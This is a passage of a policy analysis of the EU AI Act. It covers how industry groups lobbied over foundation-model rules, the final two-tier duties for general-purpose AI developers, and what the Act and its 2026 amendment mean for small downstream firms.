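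| Group | Place of its members in the supply chain | Binding duties for model developers? | Stricter tier for the largest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITAL SME | Small technology firms, many of which build on rented models | For dominant developers | Yes, with outside assessment |
| German AI Association | Small developers and small downstream firms | A short list, including documentation for customers | Opposed without clear criteria |
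| DIHK | Businesses of all sizes, mostly users | Transparency only | Doubtful |
| Allied for Startups | Start-ups throughout the chain | No special rules | No |
| DIGITALEUROPE and co-signatories | Broad digital industry | Transparency only | No |
| Bitkom | Broad digital industry | Self-regulation | No |

Martin Ragan of Cequence.io leaned towards the three governments, even though his company builds on foundation models. He told Bathke that regulation could also help him, because his customers hand over sensitive data and rules might make them more trusting. His product may explain why he still preferred lighter rules. A tool that searches contracts is probably not high-risk, so Cequence.io would have few duties of its own and little need for a developer's documentation, which would help the CV firm much more. Cequence.io would still suffer if new models reached Europe late.

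### Would self-regulation have shifted duties downstream?

*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a critique on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, went further than DIGITAL SME and claimed that the plan "shifts all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to their customers. Whether this is true depends on which text the plan is compared with. The plan shifted no more duties to customers than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which already left the CV firm with all of them, and it added a model card. Parliament's text and Spain's drafts, however, would have moved part of the burden upstream to model developers and given the CV firm a legal right to information. Under the plan, the firm would have kept its own duties without gaining that right.

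The size of that loss depends partly on what the model card contains. Among the non-paper's examples, known limitations would help the CV firm manage risks and write instructions for employers, and bias studies would help it decide what to test. The number of parameters would be useless to it. The examples do not include the origin of the training data, notice of updates or evidence of the developer's quality procedures, all of which the firm might need for its own file. The governments did promise the "necessary transparency and flow of information in the value chain", so a good code could have added these items. Spain's draft set a firmer standard, because the documentation had to let the customer comply with the Act, although developers could still protect trade secrets.

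DIGITAL SME's complaint is strongest on enforcement. If a developer refused to answer, the CV firm could report it, and the authority could publish the suspected breach. That might work on a developer that worries about its reputation. But the developer would face no sanction until others had documented repeated failures and the EU had created a new system of penalties. Meanwhile, the CV firm would have to meet its legal duties. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, made a related point in a post that Meyer quotes. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was already asking for.

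The final trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early the next morning. They then spent much longer arguing about police use of AI, and agreed on the whole Act on 8 December. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of legal rules for foundation models, but Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

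## What did the final rules give small firms?

The final Act put legal duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Codes remained only as a way for developers to show that they comply. Two days after the deal, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) judged in its statement *EU AI Act* (2023) that the outcome largely followed Spain's last proposals and in some points went less far than Parliament had wanted.

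### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 contains the lower tier. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a GPAI model must:

- document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation, and give this to the authorities on request;
- provide information to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
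- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The information for downstream firms must explain what the model can and cannot do, and must enable those firms to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect their trade secrets. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters is exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. Small developers get no exemption like the one the Council proposed in 2022.

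The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. Their developers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against attack, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The open-source exception does not cover these models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold in Spain's draft. The Commission can also move a model into the upper tier by decision, and must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

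### What DIGITAL SME asked for and what it got

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the deal, which it said "reflects many of the requests" it had made. On its main demands from 2022 and 2023, the results were mixed:

| DIGITAL SME's demand | Final Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for dominant model developers | Articles 53 and 55 | Yes |
| Outside assessment of their models | Codes of practice, standards or other proof of compliance | No |
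| A definition based on computing power, business users and end users | All three appear, but only computing power has an automatic effect | Mostly |
| Deregulation for start-ups' and medium-sized companies' models | Article 53 applies whatever the developer's size | Mostly not |
| A fair share of the work for developers | Information for downstream firms, within the limits of trade secrecy | Partly |
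| Sandboxes designed for SMEs | At least one per country, free and with priority access for SMEs | Yes, but late |
| Fines that reflect a company's size | The lower of two maximums applies to SMEs | Yes |
| A bigger role in standard-setting | Authorities must "facilitate" SMEs' participation | Partly |

The last three outcomes come from a guide for small businesses on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The guide also notes that duties for model developers should be proportionate to the type of developer, which gives start-ups some relief but no exemption.

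The alliance's clearest defeat was on outside assessment. No independent body has to check a model before release, so the CV-screening firm gets no certificate that it could show to an inspector. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code published in July 2025 is adequate for this, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

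The two user-based measures are in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to move a model into the upper tier. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It gives no figure for end users. A start-up's small but popular model therefore does not enter the upper tier automatically, though the Commission could decide to put it there.

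The match between the alliance's demands and the final rules is weak evidence that the alliance changed the text, because Spain's draft already contained much of what the alliance asked for in its December statement. If the alliance did influence the text, it most likely did so on the number of end users, a measure Spain's draft did not use. But the negotiators could just as easily have taken that measure from the Digital Markets Act. The alliance's campaigning since 2022 may have influenced Parliament or Spain earlier, but its own claim of success is not enough to establish that.

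The alliance also celebrated the regulation of very large models, which it expected to give downstream SMEs legal certainty. That part of the deal does less for many of its members than Article 53, which gives downstream firms their claim to information and also covers the smaller developers that the alliance had wanted to deregulate. The guide for small businesses says the difference between the tiers "does not matter" for a downstream firm's own compliance, which depends on how people will use its product.

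### Who is above the threshold?

DIGITAL SME thought the threshold "likely includes only three US-based companies". It did not name them, but the estimate was reasonable in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, uses GPT-4 (OpenAI), Inflection-2 (Inflection) and Gemini Ultra (Google) as benchmarks in its search for models above 10^25 FLOPs.

By February 2025, Epoch AI had counted 15 models above the threshold worldwide, according to the guide for small businesses. They included models from Saudi Arabia's Aramco and China's ByteDance, as well as Mistral Large 2. Mistral, whose prospects had worried the French government, had a model in the upper tier little more than a year after the deal. Aleph Alpha's Pharia model would probably stay in the lower tier, according to the guide.

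That count is old, and the number has almost certainly grown. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar work that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25, smaller companies will be able to reach it as computing gets cheaper. Article 51 does not mention company size, although DIGITAL SME had told its members that the criteria "exclude SMEs".

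The German AI Association worried instead that the threshold would miss important models. It pointed to a trend towards smaller models that need less hardware. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model that the guide places below the threshold, fits that description. The association thought the number of business users was a sounder criterion than FLOPs, but found the additional criteria too vague to make the law predictable. It had not yet seen the final text, and said it would carefully check the rules on information for downstream firms, because industry would adopt AI widely only if the law divided the burden fairly.

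Allied for Startups was more critical. In *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), it welcomed the sandboxes but said that the duties concerning training data, including copyrighted data, would be "unworkable for startups in practice". It also expected higher compliance costs to hurt start-ups more than established companies. The objection about cost is fair, since Article 53 has no exemption for small developers. The complaint that the requirements were "last-minute" is less fair, because Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June and the network itself had campaigned against them in October.

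### Building on someone else's model

The CV-screening firm is still the provider of a high-risk system and must still meet all the duties that come with it, but Article 53 entitles it to information about the model from its supplier. Under Article 56, codes of practice should cover how developers keep that information up to date, as Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* shows. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the July 2025 code, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), accept that downstream firms need to understand a model to comply.

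Article 25 adds a more specific duty for the firm and its supplier to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully. DIGITAL SME had announced that small firms would benefit from model contract clauses in negotiations with larger companies. But the European Commission's *Article 25* says only that the AI Office "may" develop such terms, and their use would be voluntary. In June 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) still described them as something the AI Office could develop.

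If the CV firm downloads an open model from the lower tier, Article 53 does not require the developer to give it any documentation. But Article 25 does require a written agreement between them, because its open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this would work when the firm has only downloaded a file and the developer does not know the firm exists.

Article 25 also determines when a business becomes a provider without intending to, which was ZDH's main worry. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, contrary to what ZDH wanted, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The article is unlikely to affect a workshop that adapts an ordinary quotation tool with its customer data, since it covers only systems that are high-risk or become so. But Schnurr thinks an employer that uses a general chatbot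 to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot's maker would then have to help the employer, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

A firm that retrains a model on its own data might become the developer of a new model and owe the Article 53 duties as well. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, the firm generally counts as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally has to reach 10^23 FLOPs to count as general-purpose, so the threshold for modifying a model of that size is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs.

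The CV firm would come nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Suppose the firm trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. That takes about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly 1/80,000 of the limit.

The computing-power test is convenient for small firms, but it is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, still wanted clearer guidance, perhaps based on how far the firm alters the model's behaviour or whether it repurposes the model for a high-risk use. Even a firm that becomes a developer would mainly have to document its own changes.

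### Delay and simplification

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). The Commission's power to fine the models' developers began a year later. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and small-business groups focused on postponing those duties.

DIGITAL SME's undated joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, asked the Commission to delay the high-risk duties until August 2027 at the earliest, and until at least six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. It reported that only 15 of the 45 technical standards had been published, that one member state had a working sandbox and that eight of 27 had named the authorities that would supervise the market. The alliance argued that large companies could pay lawyers to deal with the uncertainty, while small ones would have to guess or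 stop innovating. It repeated the warning about unfinished standards in a report covered by MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*. The letter did not ask for a delay to the GPAI duties. This fits the interests of members that build on other companies' models, since they must meet the high-risk duties but benefit from the GPAI ones.

SMEunited also supported a delay. When the Commission proposed one in its Digital Package of November 2025, SMEunited's president said the proposal showed an understanding that SMEs need clear rules and suitable tools before they start working on compliance. His statement, in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), does not mention general-purpose models.

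The resulting amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. DIGITAL SME got a longer delay than the minimum it had asked for, but the dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. The Article 25 duties move to the same dates. The amendment does not change the two tiers, the threshold or the developers' duties in Articles 53 and 55.

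The amendment also reduces paperwork for small providers of high-risk systems. SMEs can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the bodies that assess products must accept it. Any SME without partner or linked enterprises can now meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simpler way, an option previously limited to firms with fewer than ten staff. Quality management made up much of the compliance cost that Renda and colleagues had estimated, so the saving could be substantial, but its size will depend on which parts the Commission's guidelines allow firms to simplify. The documentation form and several other concessions also cover "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition.

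The help with sandboxes is less useful to a downstream firm. National authorities now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. It would cover only AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The CV firm rents its model, so it would not qualify.

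The amendment strengthens the wording of Article 25. It explicitly includes suppliers of AI models among those who must sign a written agreement, and it makes breaches punishable by fines. The fines give reluctant suppliers a reason to cooperate, which the three governments' plan would not have done at first. However, the duty to have an agreement binds both parties, so if a large supplier insists on its standard terms, the CV firm could apparently be fined too.

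### Do developers supply what downstream firms need?

There is little direct evidence on this so far. In interviews from 2025, companies described trouble getting information. This is suggestive, but the Article 53 duties were then very new or not yet in force. Schnurr's paper analyses the law and does not survey firms. It is part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members of the think tank, were among those that supported or contributed to the series, though the views in the paper are Schnurr's own.

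Schnurr expects problems even where everyone is willing to cooperate. A firm that rents a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company, but perhaps not with the model's developer. If its product relies on several models and outside data services, it may not know who all the suppliers are. He suggests that each company collect information from its own suppliers and pass it down the chain, but Article 25 says little about what companies further up the chain owe one another.

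He also thinks some information, such as how a developer obtained its data, may be too sensitive to give to customers and could go to regulators or a trusted third party. That might satisfy an inspector, but the CV firm would still not see the training-data information that DIGITAL SME complained about in 2022. The Act does not yet say that a supplier can meet its duty by informing a regulator instead of its customer.

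Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless they had marketed the model for such uses or knowingly accepted them. This would protect suppliers from duties they never expected. But it would also let them refuse the customers that most need their help, such as small recruitment-software companies, which have few alternatives.
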